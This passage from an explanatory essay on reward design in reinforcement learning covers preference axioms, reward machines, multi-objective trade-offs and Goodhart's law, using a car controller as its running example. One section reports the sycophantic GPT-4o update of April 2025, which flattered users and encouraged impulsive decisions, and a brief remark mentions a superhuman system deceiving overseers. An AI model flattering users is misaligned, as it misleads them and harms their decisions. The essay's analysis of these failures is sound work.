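Transitivity requires that if X is at least as good as Y, and Y is at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z. Suppose a passenger who likes 20 m/s cannot feel a difference of 0.3 m/s. Then 20.6 is as good as 20.3, and 20.3 is as good as 20, but 20.6 is noticeably worse than 20, which violates transitivity. *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems* (2026) replaces the reward with a number for each pair of alternatives, the margin by which one is preferred to the other. Unlike a single score for each alternative, these margins can represent cyclic preferences, such as X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X.

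The independence axiom requires that if one option is better than another, it stays better when both are mixed in the same proportion with the same third option. A purpose such as saving as much time as possible while keeping expected fuel use within a budget violates this axiom. Suppose a fast trip saves ten minutes but uses a litre more than the budget, while a slow trip saves no time and uses a litre less than the budget. The slow trip is better because the fast one exceeds the budget. Now suppose a fair coin toss decides which trip to take, and tails always means the slow trip. If heads means the fast trip, expected fuel use exactly meets the budget and the average time saved is five minutes. If heads also means the slow trip, no time is saved, so the option with the fast trip is now better. Bowling and colleagues use a similar example to show that constraints on expected totals can violate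 independence.

Continuity requires that if X is better than Y and Y is better than Z, some lottery between X and Z is exactly as good as Y. For example, X could be arriving a minute early, Y arriving on time and Z a fatal crash. No such lottery exists for a driver who would not accept any chance of a crash, however small, to save a minute. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, study preferences without continuity, which require several rewards in strict order of priority.

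If a purpose satisfies these four axioms, each history has a utility, and one lottery is preferred to another when its expected utility is higher. The designer can then reward each step by the change in utility it causes, and these changes add up to the utility of the whole history. The reward hypothesis is therefore almost trivially true for an agent whose reward may depend on everything that has happened. But as Bowling and colleagues note, an agent with limited memory may be unable to compute such a reward.

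To guarantee a Markov reward, they add an axiom called temporal γ-indifference. Suppose the same step t comes before either of two histories, X or Y. In terms of utility, the axiom requires

u(t, then X) − u(t, then Y) = γ(t) × [u(X) − u(Y)],

where γ(t) is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that may vary with the step. An earlier step may shrink the difference between two futures, but it cannot reverse their order. The same-side purpose breaks this axiom, because keeping left next is better after keeping left and worse after keeping right.

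Bowling and colleagues prove that a Markov reward with such a discount factor represents a purpose if and only if the purpose satisfies all five axioms. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes that designers should know what they give up when they write down a reward. The completeness axiom rules out values that cannot be compared, and the independence axiom rules out some common attitudes to risk.

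### Caution about risk

An agent that maximises expected reward prefers an even chance of 11 or nothing, worth 5.5 on average, to a certain 5. Economists model a more cautious agent by applying a function to the total reward that rises more slowly as the total grows. With square roots, the certain 5 is worth 2.24 and the gamble averages 1.66, so the agent prefers the certain 5.

A designer cannot always build this caution into a new Markov reward whose total equals f of the old total. Suppose an agent can earn 0 or 1 at each of two steps, and the state at the second step does not record what it earned at the first. The four possible reward sequences total 0, 1, 1 and 2. By the same argument as for the two stretches of road, f(0) + f(2) must equal f(1) + f(1), so f must rise as much from 1 to 2 as from 0 to 1 and cannot flatten.

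Skalse and Abate prove a more general result for discount factors of at least 0.5. If two Markov rewards rank all conceivable trajectories in the same order, one total is the other multiplied by a positive constant, plus another constant. Exceptions exist if only some trajectories are possible. When each state can be reached by only one path, the state reveals the whole history and the designer can apply any f. But that reward would depend on the details of one environment and might produce different behaviour in another.

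Penalising the variance of the total causes a similar problem. In an example from Bowling and colleagues, the agent receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses a second 0 or 1. If the penalty is large enough, it should choose the opposite of what it received, so that the total is always 1. They attribute the problem to temporal γ-indifference and fix it by adding the first result to the state.

This repair recovers the best policy, but a variance penalty also violates the independence axiom. Suppose the score is the mean minus four times the variance. A certain 1 scores 1 and a certain 0 scores 0, so the first is preferred. Now suppose a coin toss replaces each with 0 half the time. The first then has a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.25, so it scores −0.5, while the second still scores 0. The preference has reversed, even though both options were changed in the same way. An expected sum of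 rewards therefore cannot represent all of these preferences, however much memory is added.

### What must remain possible

Skalse and Abate also consider modal tasks, which concern what the agent could do as well as what it does. Their example is the instruction "you should always be able to return to the start state", which an agent can obey without ever going back.

A natural modal purpose for a car is that it must always be able to stop within the distance the driver can see. On a dry road, a car travelling at 20 m/s that brakes at 8 m/s² stops in 25 metres. On ice, where it might brake at only 1 m/s², it needs 200 metres. If the driver can see 100 metres ahead, 20 m/s is acceptable on the dry road but not on ice. A reward that depends only on speed and visible distance is the same in both cases.

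Skalse and Abate prove that every modal task has an equivalent ordinary reward in any one known environment, but that no ordinary reward is equivalent in all environments unless the modal part makes no real difference. A designer who knows the road can work out which speeds allow the car to stop and penalise the rest. Skalse and Abate consider this approach unsatisfactory because it takes detailed knowledge of the environment, which reinforcement learning is often meant to do without. A sensor that measured grip would solve the problem for the car by adding the missing information to the state, but it would have to detect the ice before the car needed to brake.

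### The average speed of a trip

Suppose the driver has an appointment and cares only about averaging 20 m/s over a trip of fixed duration. The penalty is the squared difference between the average speed and 20 m/s.

| First half | Second half | Average | Penalty on the average | Average of the squared errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 m/s | 18 m/s | 18 | 4 | 4 |
| 22 m/s | 22 m/s | 22 | 4 | 4 |
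| 18 m/s | 22 m/s | 20 | 0 | 4 |
| 22 m/s | 18 m/s | 20 | 0 | 4 |

If the penalty on the average were the sum of a separate penalty for each half, the upper two rows would add up to the same number as the lower two. The upper two add up to 8 and the lower two to 0, so no penalty that depends only on the current speed can produce this column or even rank the trips in the same order. The usual squared error gives all four trips the same penalty.

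Suppose roadworks hold the car to 10 m/s for the first third of the trip time. A car that minimises the squared error at each reading then returns to 20 m/s and averages 16.7 m/s. A car that minimises the penalty on its average speed drives the rest of the trip at 25 m/s to bring the average up to 20 m/s. A driver who also objects to speeding has to specify that separately.

To make the penalty on the average a sum of rewards, the designer can add the time t and distance d since the start of the trip to the state. The reward at each reading is then

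(d/t − 20)² at the previous reading − (d/t − 20)² now.

If the designer sets the starting penalty to zero and does not discount, the rewards add up to minus the final penalty. This is the same change-in-utility reward, but the agent has to remember only two numbers instead of the whole trip.

### What memory costs

*Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar device for a wide class of purposes. It adds a "stock" to the state, a running record of the rewards so far, rescaled to allow for discounting. If the car's reward at each reading is the number of metres it gains or loses against a steady 20 m/s, its undiscounted stock is how many metres it is ahead of schedule.

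For many purposes that depend on more than the expected total, including keeping the total near a target, they prove that the stock is the only memory of the past an agent needs. They also trained a single agent to finish the video game Pong with any of a range of requested scores, using the stock to specify the score.

Added memory multiplies the number of situations the agent must learn about. If the controller records speeds up to 40 m/s in steps of 0.1, it has about 400 states. Adding time and distance gives nearly 6 billion combinations for a ten-minute trip, because the trip has 6,000 readings and the distance, in steps of 10 metres, can take about 2,400 values. An agent that generalises between similar situations does not have to visit them all, but it still has more to learn. If it remembered every reading, it would have to distinguish between 400 to the power of 6,000 possible trips.

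The designer should therefore add as little memory as the purpose allows. Haskell (2026), in *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes*, derives the smallest sufficient memory for a class of purposes with a finite horizon. Two histories can share a memory state if they end in the same physical state, are equally good whenever the same plan follows both, and remain equivalent whenever the same next step is added to both. Two car trips with the same current speed, elapsed time and distance meet this test, even if one was delayed at the start and the other in the middle.

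*The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) compares ways of stating goals by what they can express and how easily an agent can compute with them. Most of the alternatives it lists can express more than Markov rewards. Markov rewards remain popular partly because they suit dynamic programming, which computes the value of a long sequence from the reward at its first step and the value of the rest. The paper lists the computational properties of satisficing as unknown.

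### Reward machines

Many purposes need only a few memory states. A reward machine stores these in a small automaton, which changes state when it detects certain events. The same step can then earn different rewards depending on the machine's current state, as *Counting Reward Automata* (2023) explains.

For the same-side task, the machine starts as "undecided" and moves to "left" or "right" after the car's first choice. From then on, it gives a reward of 1 whenever the car keeps to that side and 0 otherwise. If the agent observes both the machine's state and the stretch of road, the reward is Markov again and standard learning algorithms work, with at most six combined states instead of two. Toro Icarte and Klassen (2020), in *Reward Machines*, report that agents learned from less experience when they could use the machine's structure, for instance to split a task into parts.

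Standard reward machines have a fixed number of states, so they cannot keep an unlimited count. A machine with a separate state for each distance could track the distance travelled on a ten-minute trip, but not on a trip of unlimited length. Donnelly, Ferrando and Belardinelli (2025), in *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language*, remove this limit by building the machine from a language with its own memory. Standard machines also can't represent noisy rewards, because they output fixed numbers. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) extends them to handle noise.

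The machine also depends on reliable detection of events. If it wrongly records the car's first choice as "right", it will reward the wrong side from then on.

Learning is harder when the agent can't observe the machine's state and must learn what to remember. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) distinguishes tasks that reward the steps that advance the machine from tasks that don't. Without such rewards, the agent may find out only much later that an event was worth remembering.

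### Temporal logic

Designers can also write the purpose as a formula in linear temporal logic, which describes sequences with terms such as "always", "eventually" and "until". An example is "always stay below 25 m/s and eventually reach the depot". For tasks of finite length, software can translate the formula into an automaton and then into a reward machine, as *DeepDFA* (2026) describes, so the designer no longer has to invent the rewards by hand.

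Temporal logic can express some purposes that Markov rewards cannot, and the reverse is also true. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves both claims. Its proof of the first uses a ranking of four policies in a two-state environment. A formula is either true or false of a run, so when nothing is random it can only divide policies into those that satisfy it and those that do not. A reward can rank speeds of 18, 19 and 20 m/s. Linear temporal logic also describes only what happens, so it does not cover modal tasks, which concern what is possible. Skalse and Abate note that other logics, such as computation tree logic, can express many such statements.

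Purposes with no time limit are the most difficult. *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (2021) considers purposes written as formulas in linear temporal logic (LTL). It proves that an agent can find a nearly best policy, with high probability, from an amount of experience that can be bounded in advance if and only if a finite number of steps can settle the formula.

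The speed limit shows why. Suppose one controller never exceeds 25 m/s, and another has a one-in-a-million chance of doing so at each reading. Over unlimited time, the probability of a violation is zero for the first controller and one for the second. But in a ten-hour trial, with 360,000 readings, the second has about a 70 per cent chance of no violation. A longer trial would probably expose the fault, but could still miss a smaller one.

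Practical methods get round this by training the agent on a substitute, even though the designer wrote the purpose down exactly. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (2023) reports that several of them convert the formula into an automaton with extra parameters, and that the best policy for the automaton is also best for the formula only in a limit that the parameters cannot reach. The designer can instead change the purpose by giving it a deadline. If the car only has to stay below 25 m/s for the next hour, the faulty controller has about a 3.5 per cent chance of failing, and a designer who can tolerate that risk does not need to tell the two controllers apart.

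## Combining conflicting purposes at higher levels

According to Selfridge and Feurzeig, the fuel on hand is enough to score a low-level unit, but a high-level unit has to weigh conflicting purposes, risks and contingencies whose priorities change. In the car, the speed loop is a low-level unit. Suppose a trip planner above it chooses the route and the setpoint, and the driver wants to arrive on time, save fuel and avoid accidents. Ten minutes may matter more than a litre of fuel when the tank is full, but the litre matters more when the warning light is on and the next filling station is 40 km away.

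Cooper and colleagues expected the same of aircraft. An index that works well near stalling speed may be useless in level flight at twice the speed of sound. They therefore thought that an adaptive aircraft would need several indices, and would have to change their weights with the flight conditions or switch between them "in accordance with some higher goal". They wrote one such combined index as

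A₁(α₁ − a₁)² + A₂(α₂ − a₂)² + …,

where each a is a property of the aircraft, α is its desired value and A is a weight, which they called arbitrary.

Changing the index during a drive can mislead a hill-climber, just as a change of slope can. Suppose the tuning loop scores each minute by the squared speed error plus w times the squared correction. On the 2 per cent climb the settled correction is 0.2 m/s² at any gain. With w = 1, a gain of 0.5 scores 0.16 + 0.04 = 0.20. The loop then tries 0.6, which would score 0.15 with w still at 1. But if the planner raises w to 4 in that minute, the score is 0.27, and the loop goes back to 0.5. A gain of 0.5 scores 0.32 on the new index, so the loop has rejected a change that lowers the score on both indices. After each switch, the loop needs to score the old gain again before it tries a new one.

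### Four rules for two scores

Let x be a route's score for time and y its score for fuel, each between 0 and 1.

| Rule | What the planner maximises | What the designer must supply | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | w₁x + w₂y | the weights | can never select some compromises |
| Strict priority | x, with y only to break ties | an order | y almost never counts |
| Constraint | x, among routes with y ≥ c | the threshold c | no route may qualify |
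| Worst case | the smaller of x and y | a common scale | ignores the higher score |

Suppose the motorway scores (1, 0) on the two purposes, the main road (0.4, 0.4) and the back road (0, 1). With weights of w and 1 − w, the motorway's total is w, the back road's is 1 − w and the main road's is 0.4. The first two totals add up to 1, so at least one of them is always 0.5 or more. The main road therefore never has the highest total, even though it is the only route that scores above zero on both purposes.

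On a graph of the two scores, the main road lies below the straight line from the motorway to the back road, so no w selects it. If it had scored 0.6 on both, it would lie above the line, and any w between 0.4 and 0.6 would select it. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, point out that wherever the curve of best available trade-offs bends inwards, no weighted sum favours the solutions in the bend.

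When a designer gradually raises w, the planner switches abruptly from the back road to the motorway as w passes 0.5. Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley report a practical version of this difficulty in their January 2022 forum post *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI*. In their work on agents that should avoid side effects, they found that on some problems an agent with a single combined reward was much harder and slower to tune for safe behaviour than one that kept the objectives separate.

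Strict priority, or lexicographic ordering, needs no weights. If time comes first, the planner takes the motorway even when another route would save ten litres of fuel and take one second longer. Exact ties in time are rare when the measurements are precise, so fuel hardly ever affects the choice. If the planner instead ignores small differences in time, its preferences can form a cycle. Suppose it ignores differences of up to a minute, and three routes take 30, 30.8 and 31.6 minutes, with each slower route using less fuel. The planner prefers the 30.8-minute route to the 30-minute route, and the 31.6-minute route to the 30.8-minute route, because they use less fuel. But it prefers the 30-minute route to the 31.6-minute route, because the difference in time is more than a minute.

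A single number can reproduce strict priority if the scores come in steps. Suppose time has priority over fuel and both are graded in whole numbers from 0 to 10. Multiplying the time grade by 11 before adding the fuel grade is enough, because one step in time then outweighs any difference in fuel. Vamplew and colleagues note that no single number can reproduce strict priority when the scores are continuous. Each possible time score would need its own separate stretch of the number line for ranking the fuel scores, and the line doesn't have room for that many stretches.

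A constraint can require the planner to reach a minimum score for fuel. With a minimum of 0.3, it takes the main road, and with a minimum of 0.5, it takes the back road. The designer therefore needs to choose the minimum as carefully as a weight. Saving fuel beyond the minimum does not improve the evaluation, so a planner that has to arrive with 5 litres in the tank will burn everything above 5 litres to save a second.

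Constraints also make learning harder if the agent receives only the combined score. As Vamplew and colleagues explain, a running total can reach the threshold and later fall below it, so nobody can compute the combined score until the task ends. On a ten-minute trip, the agent receives a reward only at the last reading. In a partly random environment, it must also remember its running total for each purpose.

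The worst-case rule gives the motorway 0, the main road 0.4 and the back road 0, so it selects the main road, which is the compromise. But it would also choose a route that scores (0.4, 0.4) over one that scores (0.39, 1), giving up 0.6 on fuel to gain 0.01 on time.

A driver who makes the trip every day can also alternate between the motorway and the back road. That averages 0.5 on each purpose and beats the main road on both. Whether the worst-case rule favours alternating depends on the order of the calculation. If the planner averages each purpose first and then takes the lower average, alternating scores 0.5. If it takes the lower score of each trip and then averages, alternating scores 0. A company that pays for fuel and counts late arrivals monthly might want to average first, but a passenger who rides once would not. Vamplew and colleagues note that an agent can optimise the trip-by-trip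 version only if somebody combines the scores before the agent receives them.

### The units of a weight

The effect of a weight depends on the units of the quantity it multiplies. Suppose the designer adds the squared speed error to the fuel consumption in litres per 100 km, with a weight of 1 on each, so that a lower total is better. One gain setting has a squared error of 0.16 (m/s)² and uses 6 litres, and another has a squared error of 0.01 (m/s)² and uses 6.5 litres. The totals are 6.16 and 6.51, so the first setting is better. If an engineer changes the speed unit to km/h but keeps the weights, the squared errors grow by a factor of 12.96. The totals become 8.07 and 6.63, so the second setting is now better.

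A weight is an exchange rate, here the number of litres equivalent to one squared metre per second. If the designer writes it that way, anyone can check whether it is sensible and convert it when the units change.

Many designers instead rescale every score to run from 0 to 1. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) does this in training agents that search for information. The reward is the quality of the final answer plus 0.25 times the agent's progress in retrieving relevant material. Since both scores lie between 0 and 1, a completely wrong answer can never earn more than a perfect one, but the progress bonus can still outweigh smaller differences in quality. An answer of quality 0.6 with full progress gets 0.85, while an answer of quality 0.8 with no progress gets 0.8. The researchers therefore tried several weights on 3,840 saved runs before training, and counted how often each weight reversed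 the order of two answers of unequal quality.

Rescaling is less safe if the ends of the scale depend on the available options. Suppose the motorway saves 10 minutes and no fuel, the main road 4 minutes and 0.8 litres, and the back road no time and 2 litres. If the planner scores the best available route 1 and the worst 0 on each purpose, the routes get the same scores as before, (1, 0), (0.4, 0.4) and (0, 1). With weights of 0.45 on time and 0.55 on fuel, the back road wins with 0.55 to the motorway's 0.45.

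Now the map gains a mountain detour that saves no time and burns 2 litres more than usual. Nobody would take it, but it extends the fuel scale, so the three original routes now score 0.5, 0.7 and 1 for fuel. The motorway's total rises to 0.725 while the back road stays at 0.55, so the planner switches to the motorway. The worst-case rule also selects the motorway, which now scores 0.5, over the compromise, the main road, which scores 0.4. Fixing the ends of each scale in advance, at amounts of time and fuel that mean something to the driver, prevents these errors.

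### Purposes that look different distances ahead

Even when weights have the right units, the balance between two purposes can shift over time if they are discounted at different rates. Suppose a planner weighs passenger comfort and engine wear equally, but uses a discount factor of 0.9 per step for comfort and 0.99 for engine wear, because damage to the engine matters for longer. Twenty steps ahead, comfort keeps 0.9²⁰, or 12 per cent, of its weight and engine wear 0.99²⁰, or 82 per cent, so engine wear counts nearly seven times as much.

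Suppose the planner correctly predicts that at step 20 it will be able to provide either 3 units of comfort or 1 unit of engine protection. At step 0, the comfort is worth 0.36 and the protection 0.82, so it plans to protect the engine. At step 20, it plans again with equal weights, compares 3 with 1, and chooses comfort, although nothing unexpected has happened. Neither purpose alone would cause this reversal, because each has a constant discount factor.

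*Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) shows how much an agent can lose by combining objectives that have different discount factors. In its example, an agent chooses each day between play, which earns 0.5 with a discount factor of 0.5, and work, which earns 0.3 with a discount factor of 0.9. The agent adds up the two discounted totals.

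| Plan | Combined value today |
|---|---|
| Play every day | 1.00 |
| Work every day | 3.00 |
| Play today, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play for two days, then always work | 3.18 |

The agent plays today and plans to work from tomorrow, but the next day it faces the same table and plays again. It ends up playing every day, which is the worst of the four plans.

Pitis proves that any rule that avoids the problem must give up at least one of three properties that seem reasonable. The first is that the combined preferences obey the axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern. The second is that they are consistent over time, so that today's ranking of tomorrow's options matches the ranking made tomorrow. The third is that two prospects that are equally good for every purpose are equally good overall. The proof assumes that the rule must handle any set of purposes, including ones with different discount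 factors, and must give each purpose some influence.

The core of the proof is short. The axioms and the condition about equally good prospects force the combined value to be a weighted sum of the separate values. Consider two futures that differ by an amount d for comfort and are equal for engine wear. Seen from one step earlier, the difference in comfort is 0.9d, so the weighted sum differs by

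w × 0.9d,

where w is the weight of comfort. But consistency over time requires the combined value to have a discount factor γ of its own, which makes the difference γ × wd. So γ must be 0.9. Two futures that differ only in engine wear show by the same argument that γ must be 0.99. The contradiction disappears only if the two purposes share a discount factor.

Pitis's remedy is to let the weights depend on the past. After each step, the agent multiplies every weight by that purpose's own discount factor. In the example, after one day of play, play has a weight of 0.5 and work has a weight of 0.9. Playing again and then working is now worth 0.25 + 2.43 = 2.68, while working immediately is worth 2.70, so the agent keeps to its plan. The agent only has to store one extra number for each purpose, which is much less than the full history.

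The drawback of this remedy is that the first day's preferences govern all later ones. In the car, comfort would lose weight against engine wear at every step. After 200 steps engine wear would count about 190 million times as much, and the planner would in practice serve only that purpose. Pitis therefore suggests mixing the carried-over weights with fresh ones at each step, which gives up some consistency over time so that later preferences also count. He tested the idea on a version of the example in which the agent gradually comes to want only an occasional day of play. By the first day's standard, the outcome was worth 2.64 with entirely fresh weights at every step and 3.11 with 90 per cent carried over, close to the maximum of 3.20. In the second case the agent still moved to playing every tenth day. How much earlier preferences should count is a question about values and cannot be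 settled mathematically.

### Purposes that belong to several people

If the purposes belong to different people, the designer also has to decide what to ask them. One possibility is to collect only rankings. Suppose three passengers rank three routes:

- Alice prefers the motorway to the main road, and the main road to the coast road.
- Bob prefers the main road to the coast road, and the coast road to the motorway.
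- Carol prefers the coast road to the motorway, and the motorway to the main road.

A majority prefers the motorway to the main road, a majority prefers the main road to the coast road, and a majority prefers the coast road to the motorway. Majority voting therefore gives the planner a cycle instead of a ranking.

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that the problem extends beyond majority voting. Suppose a rule must turn any set of individual rankings of at least three options into one consistent group ranking. The rule must also meet two conditions. If everyone prefers one option to another, the group must too, and the group's ranking of two options must depend only on how people rank those two. The only rules that meet all these requirements make one person a dictator, whose preferences always prevail.

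Designers can avoid this problem by giving up one of the conditions. Awarding points for each place in a ranking always produces a consistent result, but adding a third option can reverse the order of two others, as the mountain detour did. Designers can also use a rule that only works for certain rankings. If the passengers are choosing a speed, and each likes a speed less the further it is from their favourite, majority voting among an odd number of passengers has no cycles. The winner is the median favourite, so passengers who favour 18, 20 and 25 m/s get 20.

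The other solution is to collect more information than rankings. Harsanyi's theorem, which Pitis uses in his proof, assumes that each person's preferences over lotteries and the group's preferences over them satisfy the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms, and that the group is indifferent between two lotteries whenever everyone in it is. Under these assumptions, the group's utility must be a weighted sum of individual utilities, plus a constant.

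The theorem does not supply the weights. A person's choices among lotteries determine their utility except for its zero point and unit, so doubling Alice's scale and halving her weight changes nothing. This is the problem of litres and metres per second again, but no physical conversion can settle it, so somebody has to judge how much Alice's gain matters against Bob's loss. The weights can even be negative unless the designer adds a further condition. Pitis deliberately did not add one, in case someone is a sociopath whose wishes ought to count against an option.

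The theorem also assumes that everyone uses the same probabilities. Suppose Alice is 90 per cent sure that a bridge is open and Bob is 90 per cent sure that it is closed. Under a proposed plan, Alice gains 1 and Bob loses 1 if the bridge is open, and the reverse happens if it is closed. Each expects to gain 0.8, so both want the plan. An agent that weights them equally gets a total of zero in either case, so it has no reason to adopt the plan.

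The three routes' scores, (1, 0), (0.4, 0.4) and (0, 1), can also be read as utilities for Alice and Bob. Harsanyi's weighted sum can never choose the compromise, but the worst-case rule can, because it ranks outcomes by the lower score. A supporter of that rule has to reject the principle that two options are equally good whenever everyone is indifferent between them. Suppose there are two coin tosses. In the first, heads gives Alice 1 and Bob 0, and tails does the opposite. In the second, heads gives both of them 1 and tails gives both 0. Each person expects 0.5 from either toss and so is indifferent, but the lower score averages 0 in the first toss and 0.5 in the second. Someone who prefers the second toss cares whether Alice and Bob benefit together, which no sum of their separate utilities can represent.

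### Whether one number is enough

Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) defended the single reward in *Reward is enough*, proposing that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward. A squirrel that minimises hunger, for instance, must perceive, plan, remember where it hid its nuts and deal with rivals. Their main example from AI was AlphaZero, which received +1 for a win and −1 for a loss and developed a range of abilities in Go that earlier researchers had tried to build separately. Their proposal goes further than the reward hypothesis, which concerns only whether a reward can express a goal.

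They wrote only briefly about conflicting purposes. They said that a scalar reward, meaning a single number, "can represent weighted combinations of objectives", and they regarded learning with several objectives as a special case that a general solution would cover.

Vamplew and colleagues replied that a list of rewards is the more general form, because it may have only one entry, while a single reward cannot always replace a list. They agreed that one number may be enough for an agent to acquire knowledge or learn to imitate. They objected that a weighted sum cannot make some trade-offs, that goals can change and that maximising one thing can be dangerous.

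They also pointed out that animals have separate drives, such as hunger and thirst, and that the relative weight the brain gives them changes with circumstances, so food is worth more to a hungry animal. This is good evidence against fixed weights but weaker evidence against a single reward, because a reward can depend on the animal's internal state, as the drive does in Keramati and Gutkin's model.

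The objection about weighted sums has a similar limit. The designer can compute the lower of the two scores at the end of each trip and use that as the reward. The planner will then choose the main road, which is the compromise, even though it receives only one number. This requires the planner to have memory and to take late rewards into account. Vamplew and colleagues acknowledge that their preferred agent also reduces the list to one number when choosing. So the practical disagreement is largely about whether somebody combines the scores before the agent receives them or the agent combines them itself.

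That difference matters most when priorities change. If a litre of fuel is worth 3 minutes, the motorway is worth 10 minutes, the main road 6.4 and the back road 6. A planner that has learned only these totals can't work out which route is best when fuel becomes more expensive. One that has recorded minutes and litres separately can recompute the totals at 6 minutes a litre. They become 10, 8.8 and 12, so it takes the back road on its next trip. It can also show the driver that this route takes 10 minutes longer than the motorway and saves 2 litres. In a larger problem, the agent would have to learn good policies for many possible priorities in advance, which takes more computing.

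The argument about safety is more speculative. To illustrate how much ability a simple reward can produce, Silver and colleagues imagined an agent that earns +1 for each round pebble and learns to use tools, persuade people and perhaps found a corporation to collect more. Vamplew and colleagues likened this agent to the thought experiment of a machine that consumes everything to make paperclips, and argued that adding objectives for safety and ethics would make such behaviour less likely. That holds only if those objectives measure the right things and carry enough weight. Vamplew and colleagues concede that their approach would not guarantee control of a superhuman system, which might deceive its overseers.

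TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) also criticized the original claim, calling it "so vague as to be almost meaningless" and complaining that the paper repeated its thesis instead of offering specific evidence. One commenter on the forum post thought the paper's arguments would equally support the claim that physics is enough. Another doubted that splitting a reward into several channels achieves anything interesting in itself, since the hard part is getting information about human values into the system at all. Vamplew and colleagues replied that separate channels make each value easier to specify, and that one channel could carry the output of a set of ethical rules. This only partly resolves the doubt, because somebody still has to write the rules.

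### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

An update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT, soon showed how a combination of signals can go wrong. OpenAI released the update on 24 and 25 April 2025. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw it on 28 April.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes training by reinforcement learning, with several reward signals used to rate each response. The signals include whether the answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether users like it, and whether it agrees with the Model Spec, OpenAI's written account of how its models should behave. OpenAI says the choice of signals and their relative weights shape the model's behaviour.

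The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, a kind of reward that Silver and colleagues had also listed. It also changed how the model used memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The user feedback probably amplified the shift, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

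Adding new signals can weaken an existing one even if its weight stays the same. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the primary signal rates a frank answer at 0.8 and a flattering one at 0.6. A new signal favours the flattering answer by 0.5 and has a weight of 0.25, so it cuts the frank answer's lead from 0.2 to 0.075. A different signal of the same size would have the same effect on its own. If the designer adds both, the flattering answer gains 0.25 and overtakes the frank one, although neither signal changed the result when tested alone. OpenAI did not publish the weights of its signals, so outsiders cannot check how much each change contributed, and the company called its own explanation an early assessment.

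The tests before release had three chances to catch the fault:

- Automated evaluations of the model's behaviour generally looked good, but none of those that decided on release measured sycophancy.
- In trials with a small number of users, people seemed to like the model.
- Some expert testers reported that its behaviour felt slightly off, though they did not name sycophancy, and some were more concerned about tone and style.

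OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reaction than to the experts' unease and released the update, a decision it later described as wrong. The user trials relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons that had supplied the new reward, so they were unlikely to reveal an error in that measure. The tuning loop that shared a speedometer with the speed loop had the same problem.

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account from the week of the withdrawal, attributes the sycophancy to too much attention to short-term feedback. A user may press thumbs-up on a flattering answer and regret the advice a month later. OpenAI said it would weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. It also said that no single default personality could suit the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week, and it planned to let users choose among several. Letting users choose avoids part of the problem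 of combining people's preferences, since it doesn't require a common ranking, but a user who chooses flattery may still be worse off for it.

In the second account, OpenAI announced that it would change the rule as well as the weights. From then on, problems with behaviour, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, could block a release even when the user trials looked good. This moved good behaviour from the weighted sum to the constraints. OpenAI also accepted that some of these constraints would rest on proxy measurements or testers' judgement.

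### Priorities in words

The Model Spec already explicitly discouraged sycophancy when OpenAI trained the faulty update, but agreement with the spec was one of several considerations during training. A written instruction to put one aim above another makes a trained model do so only as far as the training signals and their weights reproduce that priority.

Texts of this kind can be analysed to some extent. Suppose an owner instructs the trip planner, in strict order of priority, to never endanger anyone, obey the speed limit, and arrive on time. If each instruction is either obeyed or broken, there are eight possible combinations, and the order ranks them all. Weights of 4, 2 and 1 give the same ranking, because each weight is greater than the sum of the weights below it. The owner can check the ranking before the trip and see, for example, that the planner will exceed the speed limit to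 avoid a skidding lorry but never to arrive on time.

Instructions that are a matter of degree are harder to analyze. Every trip carries some risk of an accident, so if any risk counts as endangering someone, giving safety strict priority means the car can never be driven. If only a serious risk counts, somebody has to decide whether one chance in a million is serious, because the instruction sets a constraint without giving its threshold. An owner who writes that safety should "generally" come before punctuality hasn't specified when exceptions apply or how much added risk a gain in punctuality would justify.

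Words can still cover cases that nobody has a formula for, and people can argue about them in advance. The owner can look for gaps by giving several readers the same text and the same difficult trips, then asking what the planner should do. If they all agree, the text probably settles those trips. If half would wait for a storm to pass and half would drive slowly, the text leaves that trade-off to the person or system interpreting it.

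## Why optimising an imprecise evaluation function can lower the true value

In the 1950s, engineers who minimised the squared error of a third-order system often got a response that oscillated too much to use. Cooper and colleagues attributed this to optimising a system on an index, such as squared error, and then judging it by qualities that nobody could write into the index, such as damping. In 1960, no index existed that even an inexperienced designer could apply with confidence to any control problem. They advised using each index only on the kinds of problem where it had already given reasonable results.

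Squared error is a proxy here, an evaluation function that stands in for the true objective but differs from it in some cases. The true objective is the ranking of outcomes that the purpose implies. Goodhart's law concerns such proxies. It is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about British monetary policy, and people usually quote it in Marilyn Strathern's 1997 wording: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

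The measure can fail for several reasons, which the law does not explain. An optimiser may take resources from something the proxy leaves out, pick options whose scores are high by luck, or move into conditions where nobody has checked that the proxy matches the purpose. These failures can occur even when the sensor has no bias like the speedometer's.

### Quantities the proxy leaves out

Suppose an agent divides 10 units of some resource between x and y. The true value is √x + √y, so each further unit of either adds less than the one before. The proxy counts only x.

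| x (the proxy) | y | True value |
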